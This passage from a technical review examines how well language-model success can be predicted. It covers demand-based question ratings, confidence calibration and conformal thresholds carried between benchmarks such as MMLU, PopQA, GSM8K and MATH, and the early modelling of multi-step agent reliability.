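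| HELM-Lite | Mathematics | 1,312 | Weak for all methods; a simpler predictor beat the generic one |
| HELM-Lite | Law | 1,557 | Neither simpler predictor beat the generic one |
| HELM-Lite | Common sense, medicine and other exam subjects | 1,416 | Some predictive power remained, but a simpler predictor beat the generic one |

Arithmetic was one of the better cases, but a generic predictor with randomly chosen reference questions scored below 0.4 there, which is worse than guessing. Elsewhere, the choice of reference questions made little difference.

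The specific predictor also lost its lead on some of these blocks, occasionally to a predictor fitted to only 100 of the same model's answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a predictor fitted to thousands of examples can pick up patterns that hold only in the training datasets. Second, the researchers chose among several fitting methods by comparing scores on validation questions from those same datasets, which favoured methods that exploited such patterns. A further check slightly supports the second reason, because cutting the reasoning datasets' training set to 3,000 questions changed the results little, except for arithmetic, where they changed more, in both directions. But 3,000 is still thirty times 100, so the check doesn't rule out the first reason. The researchers suggest choosing the method on data that differ from the training data. For the council, that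 would mean comparing candidate predictors on a topic that none of them had been fitted to.

An operator with several models would also want to know which to use for a given task. According to its introduction, the paper tests how well the generic predictor can select a model, but its experiments section reports no such test.

### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, an overlapping group of researchers (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) then replaced the predictor's embeddings with ratings of what a question demands from whoever answers it. Of the 18 scales, eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two measure how unusual the question is and how much time it takes to read and complete. A separate number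 from 0 to 100 records how hard it is to get the answer right by guessing, so an open question scores higher than a multiple-choice one.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to "5 or above". The levels roughly follow human success rates: at level 3, almost any random group of 1,000 people would include someone who answers correctly, while most groups of 100 would not. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) writes this rule of thumb as

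L = log_B(√B / p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed. With B = 10, a question that 0.3% of people can answer is at about level 3. That later work estimates p from human test results, adjusted for who took the tests, whereas the original ratings rely on written descriptions of each level.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated each question on each scale by reading the written descriptions and the question, reasoning step by step and giving a number. It did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five of the researchers checked a sample of 900, with three people rating each item. GPT-4o's agreement with the humans' consensus ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.7 is generally considered good. The humans' initial agreement with each other was 0.83.

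*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the study, gives an example of how the ratings predict success. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning, so it correctly answers about half the questions at those levels. Typical questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, demand only levels 2 and 1 respectively, and the model answers 90.5% of that benchmark correctly. OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demands around 4 or even 5 on some scales, and the model's accuracy drops to 13.3%.

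The success predictor is a random forest that learns from the 19 numbers and one subject model's results, rather than applying this comparison directly. The researchers trained one for each of 15 language models, from the early Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. They compared these with two predictors that learn from the question's wording. One was a random forest using GloVe embeddings, which are older and simpler than those in the 2024 study. The other was an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they fine-tuned to predict success from the full text.

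Fitting the demand-based forest took four seconds per subject model, compared with 300 hours on one graphics processor for the fine-tuned LLaMA. The four seconds don't include rating the questions. GPT-4o would have to rate each new question on all 18 scales before the forest could make a prediction, and for a cheap subject model this could cost more than running the model itself.

### From unseen questions to unseen benchmarks

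The study reports AUROC and expected calibration error. To calculate expected calibration error, researchers sort the predictions into bins and measure the gap between the average prediction and the observed success rate in each bin. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more questions. An error of 0.02 means an average gap of two percentage points. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones.

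| Predictor and measure | Unseen questions | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, AUROC | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| GloVe embeddings, AUROC | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, AUROC | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Demand ratings, calibration error | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| GloVe embeddings, calibration error | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA, calibration error | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.121 |

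On randomly held-back questions, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned model rank equally well, so a developer who ran only that test would have little reason beyond better calibration to prefer the ratings. The ratings rank better on new tasks, and their lead grows on new benchmarks. They also stay much better calibrated, although their calibration error more than triples.

The embeddings' AUROC of 0.480 is below chance, and for GPT-4o it was as low as 0.398. A predictor can score below chance even if nothing it learned is false. Suppose three benchmarks of equal size have success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and the predictor can only assign each one the average success rate of the other two. It then predicts 45% for the easiest benchmark, 60% for the middle one and 75% for the hardest. When all these predictions are ranked together, the AUROC is 0.22. This effect may explain some of the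 drop in the embeddings' AUROC. The same effect would have applied to the demand ratings, but they still did much better than chance.

A single figure per model can also make a predictor look more useful than it is. In the *Nature* version, GPT-4o's accuracy ranges from 27.2% on a chemistry benchmark to 98.9% on date calculations. With gaps this wide, a predictor can achieve a high AUROC largely by distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. An operator with one kind of request cares more about how well the ratings separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong within one benchmark, which the overall AUROC doesn't show. Calibration error has a similar weakness, since predictions that are too high for one benchmark and too low for another can cancel out within a bin.

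The drop was generally larger for reasoning models, which the averages don't show. From unseen questions to unseen benchmarks, the demand-based predictor's AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09 for the ordinary language models and by 0.08 to 0.14 for the six reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. For o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, its AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.710, compared with 0.704 for the fine-tuned LLaMA, so it was only slightly better at ranking questions by how likely o1 was to answer them correctly. This matters because the leading systems today are reasoning models far stronger than o1.

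The practical effect of such a loss can be estimated by assuming that the predictor's scores for o1's successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width. Without a predictor, about 16% of o1's answers are wrong. If an operator accepts only the half of the questions with the highest scores, the error rate among accepted answers is about 3% at the AUROC for unseen questions (0.853) and about 8% at the AUROC for unseen benchmarks. The predictor still halves the error rate on unseen benchmarks, but an operator who had planned for 3% would get more than twice as many errors.

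The predictor also failed differently on o1 and GPT-4o. For o1, AUROC dropped sharply, while calibration error barely changed, from 0.011 to 0.015. For GPT-4o, AUROC held up fairly well, going from 0.882 to 0.826, but calibration error quadrupled to 0.058. An operator could repair much of the GPT-4o predictor by recalibrating it on some marked answers, but this would do little for the o1 predictor, whose main loss was in ranking.

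Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the overall decline. Their 63 tasks leave large gaps in the possible combinations of demands, so a new benchmark may require a combination missing from the predictor's training data. There are also too few very hard questions to show where the best models start to fail. They hypothesize that a wider range of training questions would raise the predictor's performance on new benchmarks to its level on unseen questions. The shortage of hard questions has probably worsened since then, because stronger models fail less often, leaving fewer failures to train a predictor on.

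The choice of benchmarks also limits how far the results apply to deployment. The researchers left out tasks with long answers or several valid answers because automatic marking would have been unreliable, but such tasks make up much of what people ask AI systems to do.

Even a small change of task can make a prediction of a model's success wrong. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) studies language models that estimate the probability of an outcome for an individual. It finds that success on fields with known answers often fails to carry over to a specific field without them. For example, a model that predicts the answers to some survey questions well may do badly on another question. Asking the model to rate its own skill from a task description was also unreliable. Within many tasks, though, the models were more accurate where their estimates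 were more extreme, so even badly calibrated estimates could help an operator decide which cases to refuse.

### Later versions and smaller sets of ratings

The *Nature* version reports the same averages as the preprint but describes the drop on new benchmarks more mildly. In its supplement, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the predictor mattered by removing some of them.

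They first kept only the three numbers for unusualness, time and guessing. These alone gave an average AUROC of 0.742 on unseen questions, so a fair part of success on current benchmarks is predictable without any rating of ability or knowledge. On unseen benchmarks, AUROC was 0.644. Removing the same three numbers from the full set lowered AUROC on unseen benchmarks only from 0.747 to 0.731, so the full predictor depends little on them. This matters for deployment because the guessing score hardly varies when users ask only open questions.

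With only the six most useful ratings, AUROC on unseen benchmarks was 0.742, almost as high as with all 19. For o1, the six ratings gave a higher AUROC than the full set (0.737 against 0.710) but worse calibration. This suggests that the full predictor picks up some patterns that don't transfer. The comparison slightly favors the smaller set, because the researchers chose the six using results from all the benchmarks, including those they later held back.

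They also trained one predictor for all 15 models, adding a label for the model to the 19 numbers. It did about as well as the separate predictors on unseen questions (0.838) and slightly worse on unseen benchmarks (0.735). Unlike the generic predictor of 2024, it can't describe a model outside the original 15, so new models still need to be tested.

Other researchers can now reuse the ratings. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses them as inputs to predictors that estimate the risk of failure before a model answers. An independent test of transfer would be more informative, because the team that wrote the scales also served as the human raters, chose the benchmarks and trained the predictors. A different team's choice of benchmarks could give a larger or smaller drop.

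### Probes that read activations

The demand ratings describe how difficult a question is for humans, while a probe on a model's activations can in principle detect what is difficult for that particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues, who used such probes, compared the two kinds of difficulty on mathematics problems with both human and model results. They found that the activations reflect a kind of difficulty different from the human kind, and that the difference grows when models reason for longer.

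This could help explain why the demand ratings transfer less well for reasoning models. If a question that most people find hard is no longer especially hard for a model with time to reason, a scale based on human success rates will overstate its difficulty for that model. Zhou and colleagues' explanation, a shortage of hard questions, would produce a similar decline, and both causes could contribute.

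Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes' predictions to send each question to one of several models. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, this could do better than the best single model while cutting the cost of running the models by up to 70%. A predictor used this way needs to compare models on the same question, so it can be useful even if all its probabilities are somewhat too high.

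Good results on mathematics and on coding don't show that one probe would work for both. A probe may respond to a general sign that the model is likely to fail, or to features of hard mathematics problems that are irrelevant to legal questions. A researcher would have to train the probe on one subject and test it on the other to find out which. In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues found partial transfer and poor calibration on new tasks, which is a reason to expect some loss in performance.

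A new version of the model also has different activations, so the developer would have to check the probe again and probably retrain it. A question's demand ratings stay the same when the model changes, but the forest that turns them into a probability still needs results from the new version.

### Unpredictable models or poor features?

Pacchiardi and colleagues concluded from the weak results on new material that language models have low inherent predictability. They acknowledged that more informative features might do better, but suggested that the models' randomness might set a limit. The difference matters to an operator because better features could make the same system much more predictable, whereas a limit inherent in the system could only be overcome by switching to a different one.

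Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the error of the best available predictor, so one predictor's poor performance doesn't prove that a system is unpredictable, because someone else might build a better predictor.

Randomness is also an unlikely reason for the drop in the 2024 study. The researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. More importantly, the random split and the harder splits used the same recorded answers, including those to arithmetic and legal questions, so any randomness in the answers was the same across splits. The splits differed in how much the predictor had been trained on similar questions.

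Another possible explanation is that individual questions within a dataset were never very predictable. On the random split, a predictor could have improved its score by learning to identify each dataset and how often models succeed on it. The harder splits remove that advantage. The study's overall figures can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require the AUROC for each dataset.

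Other results in the study suggest that the features limited the score. OpenAI's embeddings generally did better than simpler ones on the validation data, but on the held-back data they often did worse than Word2vec, a much older method that represents each word as a list of numbers and averages the lists. If the models themselves had set the limit, a cruder description of the questions should not have raised the score.

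The 2025 comparison provides the strongest evidence because it changes the features while keeping the same 15 subject models and held-back benchmarks. Average AUROC on those benchmarks was 0.480 with GloVe embeddings and 0.747 with demand ratings, which shows that weak features can make models look inherently unpredictable when they aren't. The comparison doesn't rerun the 2024 experiment, which used newer embeddings and other datasets.

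Lugoloobi and colleagues' results are a reason for similar caution, because at high reasoning effort a non-linear probe extracted information from the activations that the linear probe couldn't.

Still, predictability must have some limit. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues separate uncertainty that better features could remove from uncertainty that would remain. Their second group includes lucky guesses, memorised test questions, random variation in the models' outputs, and changes in the answer when someone rewords the question. They add that mistakes in the automatic marking and in the ratings make the models look less predictable than they are.

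Some of these sources are less fixed than the grouping implies. A developer who can search the training data could identify which questions the model has memorised. Two wordings of a question may receive identical demand ratings, but a predictor that uses the text or the activations can still distinguish them. Random variation is the only source that no predictor can anticipate before the model answers, and researchers can measure it directly by asking the same question many times. If the model is right every time or wrong every time, any remaining prediction error is due to the predictor.

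The evidence therefore favours poor features as the main explanation for the weak transfer in 2024, but it doesn't show that good features would eliminate the loss. With the best set of ratings tried so far, AUROC for o1 on unseen benchmarks was only 0.737. To test Zhou and colleagues' hypothesis about wider training data, researchers could add benchmarks to the training set a few at a time and measure whether predictions improve on held-out benchmarks. If the scores stopped rising well below the level for unseen questions, and repeated attempts showed little randomness, the predictor would still be missing something about the questions or the model.

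## Experiments that carry calibrated confidence from one benchmark to another

A developer who already has a confidence score for a model may still need to convert it into a probability, or into a decision to accept or refuse an answer. Either step requires graded answers, and existing benchmarks are the easiest source of them. Several experiments from 2026 test whether a correction or an acceptance threshold learned on one benchmark works on another when the model and its confidence score stay fixed.

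### Twelve transfers between four benchmarks

Fedorova and colleagues calibrated confidence estimates for the small model Qwen3-8B and also tested how well the calibration carried over from one benchmark to another. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and two that ask for short factual answers, TriviaQA and PopQA. Qwen3-8B answered 83.3% of questions correctly on MMLU, 75.4% on MMLU-Pro, 62.0% on TriviaQA and 21.1% on PopQA.

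To get a confidence score, the researchers showed Qwen3-8B each question again with its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The score is the probability the model gave to "True", divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". They then corrected these scores in several ways:

- Simple calibration sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin.
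- Topic calibration also corrects the scores within groups of questions that have similar content.
- Reasoning calibration uses groups based on ten yes-or-no questions about the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, retracts an earlier claim or treats several answers as plausible. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, answered these questions after reading only the reasoning.

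The researchers fitted each correction on one benchmark and tested it, unchanged, on held-out questions from another. The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better. For comparison, the "constant" column gives the score of a predictor that assigns every question the success rate of the benchmark in the second column.

| Tested on (score without calibration) | Calibrated on | Constant | Simple | Topic | Reasoning | Topic and reasoning |
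|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (0.233) | MMLU | 0.139 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.119 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.185 | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| | PopQA | 0.526 | 0.439 | 0.432 | 0.240 | 0.269 |
| MMLU-Pro (0.359) | MMLU-Pro | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| | MMLU | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.164 | 0.168 |
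| | PopQA | 0.480 | 0.461 | 0.459 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| TriviaQA (0.294) | TriviaQA | 0.236 | 0.209 | 0.186 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.190 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.176 |
| | PopQA | 0.403 | 0.319 | 0.271 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| PopQA (0.382) | PopQA | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| | MMLU | 0.553 | 0.464 | 0.468 | 0.245 | 0.259 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 0.461 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.203 | 0.204 |
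| | TriviaQA | 0.334 | 0.242 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.169 |

Simple calibration fitted on MMLU works almost as well on MMLU-Pro as calibration fitted on MMLU-Pro itself (0.187 against 0.184, where lower is better). When it is fitted on PopQA and applied to MMLU, the score is 0.439, more than three times the 0.137 from calibrating on MMLU and much worse than the 0.233 from not calibrating at all. Simple calibration scored worse than no calibration in five of the twelve transfers, and PopQA was the source or the target in all five.

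The constant column suggests why. On MMLU itself, simple calibration scores 0.137, and always predicting 83.3% scores 0.139. So the model's confidence in its answers contained very little information about which ones were right, and calibration mainly fitted the predictor to Qwen3-8B's success rate on MMLU, or base rate. The base rate is the first thing to go wrong on another benchmark. A predictor calibrated on PopQA predicts a success rate of about one in five, but Qwen3-8B succeeds on more than four in five MMLU questions.

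The base rate doesn't explain everything. The success rates on TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro differ by only 13 points, and a constant prediction taken from TriviaQA would score 0.204 on MMLU-Pro. Simple calibration from TriviaQA does worse, at 0.255, so the same confidence score must have meant something different on the two benchmarks. The change of format is a plausible cause, because the model sees the alternatives when it judges its answer on MMLU-Pro but sees only the answer on TriviaQA. But the subjects differ too, and four benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations.

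The Brier score also doesn't show whether a predictor is too confident or not confident enough. Simple calibration scores about equally badly when carried from MMLU to PopQA (0.464) and from PopQA to MMLU (0.439). But from MMLU to PopQA the predictor is far too confident and lets wrong answers through, while from PopQA to MMLU it is underconfident and leads an operator to reject a great many right ones.

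### Why signs in the reasoning transfer better than topics

Reasoning calibration had a lower (better) Brier score than topic calibration in all twelve transfers. In seven of them, it also scored better than simple calibration fitted on the test benchmark. For example, on MMLU, reasoning calibration transferred from TriviaQA scored 0.128, while simple calibration fitted on MMLU's own marked answers scored 0.137.

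Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topic groups from one benchmark may represent the questions in another poorly. Their software finds topics by clustering the source benchmark's questions, and it can assign a new question only to an existing cluster. If the source consists of film and football trivia, a question about contract law joins whichever cluster its wording most resembles and receives a correction learned from film or football. By contrast, a question such as "Does the reasoning express uncertainty?" means the same thing for law as for football.

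A comparison within MMLU supports this. The researchers looked at answers with an initial confidence of 90–100% in six topics, including nutrition, computer security and applied ethics. In all six, simple calibration gave too high a probability to answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low a probability to the rest. A correction learned on one topic would therefore move the estimates in the right direction on the others.

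Reasoning groups may also partly adjust for a change in difficulty. If harder questions make the model hesitate more often, more of its answers fall into the groups with low success rates, and the average prediction drops without any new marked answers. Question length corrected the parking-permit estimate in much the same way. But the adjustment is incomplete. When carried from PopQA to MMLU, reasoning calibration scores 0.240, still slightly worse than no calibration.

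Adding topics to the reasoning groups improved the score on all four benchmarks when calibration and test questions came from the same benchmark, but worsened it in eleven of the twelve transfers between benchmarks. A developer who chose between the two versions using held-out questions from the source benchmark would therefore pick the one that usually scores worse on other benchmarks. Pacchiardi and colleagues had already suspected this problem in their own study.

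Some of the advantage may also come from the model that reads the reasoning, Gemma4-31B, which has about four times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. When the smaller Qwen3-4B answered the ten questions instead, reasoning calibration was no better than topic calibration on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and worse on PopQA, even when the benchmark stayed the same. The transfer tests used only Gemma4-31B. An operator would have to run that second model on every answer.

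### A threshold learned on easy questions

An operator who only has to accept or refuse answers can carry over a threshold instead of probabilities. In *Pause and Reflect*, Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

They had small models attempt each problem 16 times. A separate model rated the quality of every attempt, and the attempts then voted on the answer, with better-rated attempts counting for more. The winning answer's share of the vote served as the confidence score. With 200 marked problems and conformal risk control, the researchers chose the lowest threshold that should keep wrong answers to at most 10% of all problems. (As before, this is not a limit on selective error.)

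The next table shows the results of applying the threshold to the other set. The last two columns show the results after they chose a new threshold using 25 marked problems from that set. All figures are averages over repeated random samples.

| Model | Threshold from → used on | Accuracy without refusals | Wrong answers, share of all problems | Coverage | Wrong answers after recalibration | Coverage after recalibration |
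|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 73% → 72% | 7.3% | 70% | 5.4% | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 71% → 74% | 14.0% | 82% | 8.5% | 68% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 87% → 62% | 26.1% | 86% | 8.4% | 41% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | MATH → GSM8K | 62% → 87% | 2.1% | 65% | 6.6% | 86% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 91% → 59% | 40.9% | 99% | 6.1% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 59% → 91% | 0.1% | 9% | 6.4% | 91% |

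Two models scored much lower on MATH than on GSM8K, and their thresholds failed to transfer in either direction. Thresholds set on GSM8K led to error rates of 26% and 41% on MATH, against a target of 10%. Thresholds set on MATH kept errors on GSM8K far below the target, but only by withholding answers to problems that the models could solve. Gemma-4-E4B would have answered 91% of GSM8K correctly, but the threshold allowed it to answer only 9% of the problems.

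Gemma's result on MATH shows that a threshold can offer almost no protection. The model got about 9% of GSM8K problems wrong, which was already within the 10% limit, so meeting the limit required refusing almost no answers. On MATH, the same threshold let 99% of answers through. With a stricter threshold, set for 5% errors on GSM8K, Gemma still gave wrong answers to 34% of MATH problems, and R1-Qwen-1.5B to 15%.

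Gu and colleagues split the change in errors into two parts, using the identity

share of problems answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy without refusals) × (share of wrong answers that pass the threshold)

The first factor measures difficulty, and the second measures how the confidence score behaves. With the 5% target, R1-Qwen-1.5B's wrong answers were 2.93 times as common on MATH as on GSM8K, and each was 1.14 times as likely to pass the threshold. Together, these made the error rate about 3.3 times as high. Most of the increase therefore came from difficulty, as it did in the other transfers from GSM8K to MATH that exceeded their target.

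Qwen3-1.7B is an exception to the rule that moving to easier questions is safe. It was slightly more accurate on GSM8K than on MATH, so wrong answers were 0.89 times as common there. But at the 10% target, wrong answers were 1.65 times as likely to pass the threshold, because the model's 16 attempts more often agreed on the same wrong answer. As a result, the error rate rose to 14%. An operator therefore can't assume that an old threshold will hold just because the new questions are a little easier.

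### What 25 marked answers can repair

Recalibrating on 25 marked problems from the new set brought the average error below 10% in all six cases. Gu and colleagues describe lower coverage, which they call yield, as the drawback. Coverage did fall in four cases, but it rose in the other two because the old threshold had been much too strict. For Gemma on GSM8K, it rose from 9% to 91%.

Rounding makes the results with 25 marked problems look slightly better than they should. With a 10% target, conformal risk control requires (errors accepted + 1)/26 to be at most 0.1, so only one error can be accepted and the expected error rate is at most 2/26, or 7.7%. With 50 marked problems, four errors can be accepted and the expected rate can reach 9.8%. In two of the six cases, the average error with 50 or 100 marked problems exceeded the target by at most 1.6 points. The larger samples produced thresholds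 with expected error rates closer to the target, so ordinary variation could push the results above it.

Because of rounding, the rule also needs a minimum number of marked answers, which is nine for a 10% target, 19 for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target. With fewer, the rule allows no answers.

The guarantee holds on average across possible calibration samples, but an operator draws only one. When Gu and colleagues calibrated R1-Qwen-1.5B on 200 MATH problems and tested it on other MATH problems, the average error was 9.8%, but half of the calibration samples gave an error above 10%. Recalibration corrects the systematic error caused by changing benchmarks but does not remove this sampling error.

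Gemma's recalibrated threshold has a more serious weakness. It accepts answers to 19% of MATH problems, and 6.1% of all the problems get an accepted answer that is wrong. That meets the method's 10% target, but selective error, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is about 0.061/0.19, or 32%. Marking more problems doesn't help, since accuracy among accepted answers was only 68.5% even with 200 marked. Too many of Gemma's wrong answers on MATH have the same high vote share as its right ones, so no threshold can separate them.

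### Limiting the errors among accepted answers

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets its threshold for selective error directly. It studies language models that judge which of two responses to a request is better, and it counts a judgment as correct if it matches a human's preference. To reduce the effect of response order, the researchers ask each judge twice, swapping the order the second time, and average the two probabilities.

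The rule scores each possible threshold by the judgments it accepts. With a 10% target, each correct judgment adds 0.1 to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The rule picks the most permissive threshold with a score of at least 1, which takes ten correct judgments if there are no errors, or 19 if there is one.

The researchers tested four judges, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three benchmarks of human preferences. They repeatedly split 2,000 comparisons from each benchmark into random halves, one for calibration and one for testing. The target for selective error was 10%, and the average was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case.

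Badshah and colleagues claim that this limit holds for any judge when the calibration and test data are exchangeable, but there is a simple counterexample. Suppose a judge guesses by tossing a coin and attaches a random confidence to each guess. In at least about one in a thousand calibration sets, its ten most confident guesses will all be right by luck. The rule will then accept future guesses above that confidence, and half of them will be wrong. The proof fails because it treats the calibration examples and the new example as interchangeable even after the calibration examples alone have determined the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues identified this difficulty for losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold changes. The effect appears to be small with informative confidence scores and 1,000 calibration examples, as in Badshah and colleagues' experiments.

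A change of benchmark is a much larger threat, as the researchers' figures for one judge show. Qwen2.5-32B is wrong on 10.6% of the comparisons in RewardBench, and the rule accepts 98.3% of its judgments. On MT-Bench the same judge is wrong on 21.6%, and the rule accepts only 50.2%. If an operator used the RewardBench threshold on MT-Bench and it again accepted 98.3% of the judgments, at least 20% of those accepted would be wrong, twice the target, even if every refused judgment had been an error. Using the MT-Bench threshold on RewardBench would probably refuse more judgments than necessary, because that threshold is stricter than RewardBench requires.

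### Differences within a single benchmark

A threshold can also miss its target when the benchmark stays the same. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied systems that look up passages to check a claim. Their method selects every passage whose estimated probability of supporting the claim is above a threshold. The target is to select at least one genuine supporting passage for 90% of the claims that have one. This target covers only finding evidence, so a system can meet it and still reach the wrong verdict.

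The data came from two collections of claims, FEVER and VitaminC. VitaminC pairs each claim with different revisions of a Wikipedia paragraph, some of which support it and some of which contradict it. A threshold set on VitaminC reached 91.9% on other VitaminC claims and 93.5% on FEVER, but a threshold set on FEVER reached only 77.9% on VitaminC. The FEVER threshold selected passages with a support probability of at least 0.595, compared with 0.082 for the VitaminC threshold. On VitaminC, the FEVER threshold therefore discarded many valid passages that the scoring model had rated as weak.

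The FEVER threshold also fell short on FEVER itself, at 83.3%, when Jenkins and Cardei split the claims into calibration and test halves in dataset order. When they shuffled the claims first, the result rose to an average of 88.6% over five draws. They attribute the difference to the Wikipedia pages behind the claims, which probably vary in how easy the evidence is to recognise. Shuffling spreads each page's claims over both halves. A company can't shuffle next month's requests into this month's calibration data, so the unshuffled test is closer to deployment.

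### How far these results reach

The twelve transfers suggest two checks an operator can make before marking any new answers: whether the new questions have the same format as the old ones, and whether the system's error rate on the source benchmark was already close to the target. If it was, the threshold has hardly been tested. The base rate caused the most trouble in the transfers, but the operator can't know it without marking some answers from the new setting.

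The second check matters more as models improve. The models in the transfer tests on question answering and maths had about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and leading models are far more accurate on the same benchmarks. If a strong model makes almost no errors on its source benchmark, a threshold set there would not need to refuse any answers, as with Gemma on GSM8K. The strong model's confidence scores may be better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but these experiments don't test that.

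Marking mistakes also matter more with better models, because when real errors are rare, false ones can use up the whole error allowance. Gu and colleagues tried the larger Qwen3-14B on MATH without changing the benchmark. With a target of 2% errors, the rule refused every problem in 90% of the samples. They attribute this partly to the automatic marking, which rejected equivalent answers such as −0.25 for −1/4. Short-answer benchmarks have the same weakness, because a correct answer in unexpected wording counts as a failure. This could explain some of the apparent change in success rate between PopQA and the multiple-choice benchmarks.

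As in the experiments on unseen benchmarks, almost all of these tests used questions with one short answer or a choice between two responses, so they don't cover open-ended work.

Jenkins and Cardei ran a small test of their threshold in a working system. They turned 60 VitaminC claims into questions, had software search 15,000 passages for evidence and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the answers, which they split into 194 claims. Most of these were remarks about missing context, a kind of claim that the calibration data didn't contain. The search had found a supporting passage for 18 claims, and the method selected one for 17 of them, in line with its target. The search had found no support for the other 176, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The system labelled more than half of the unsupported claims as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims for which it had no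 evidence either way.

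## Evidence from agents that act over many steps

Nearly all the experiments so far asked an AI system for one short answer. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a command line and reacting to what they return. For example, if a resident wants to move a parking permit to a new address, a question-answering system explains how, while an agent looks up the resident, checks the rules, changes the record, takes the payment and sends a confirmation.

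An agent's success is harder to predict because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the agent opens the wrong resident's record, everything after that is wrong too. Changing the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's instructions and tools, can also change the result, even if the model stays the same. The environment may also change, for example when a website moves a page that the agent needs.

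Success is also harder to score. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, counts a task as solved if the final database matches the expected one, so an agent that changes the right booking without checking the customer's identity still passes.

### How small errors grow

Suppose the permit task takes 20 steps, every step must be right, and mistakes occur independently. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99^20, or 82%, of such tasks. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. Predicting 99% per step when the true rate is 98% therefore overestimates the completion rate by 15 percentage points. Over 100 steps, the same two rates give completion rates of 37% and 13%.

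In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose the agent gets every step right on half of the requests, which are routine, and 96% of steps right on the other half. The average is still 98% per step, but the agent now completes 72% of tasks because the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer tasks. Clustering helps a predictor that can tell the two kinds of request apart, since their success rates are 100% and 44%. If a predictor can't tell them apart, its estimate will be wrong as soon as the share of routine requests changes.

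Agents can also repair mistakes. If an agent gets 98% of steps right and notices and fixes half of its errors, only 1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes 82% of 20-step tasks. If it fixes nine in ten errors, it completes 96%. Predictions therefore have to account for repairs as well as mistakes, and the chance of a repair depends on the environment. A coding agent can run the tests and try again, but a customer-service agent that has paid the wrong person may not get the money back.

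Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how agents built on 15 models coped with faulty tools. They introduced faults such as time-outs and server errors into 20% of tool calls, and most agents completed nearly as many tasks as before. But the test was milder than the 20% figure suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retried a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery, so only about one fault in ten, or 2% of all calls, would have reached the agent. The test also doesn't show whether agents notice their own mistakes, such as misreading a rule, because these don't trigger an error message as a server fault does.

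### Separating the model from its scaffold

Agent developers often want to predict success for a combination of model and scaffold that nobody has tested. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and estimates

P(success) = σ(θ − β), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

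If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If ability is 2 higher, it is 88%. Ge and colleagues split the agent's ability into one number for the model and one for the scaffold:

P(success) = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β)

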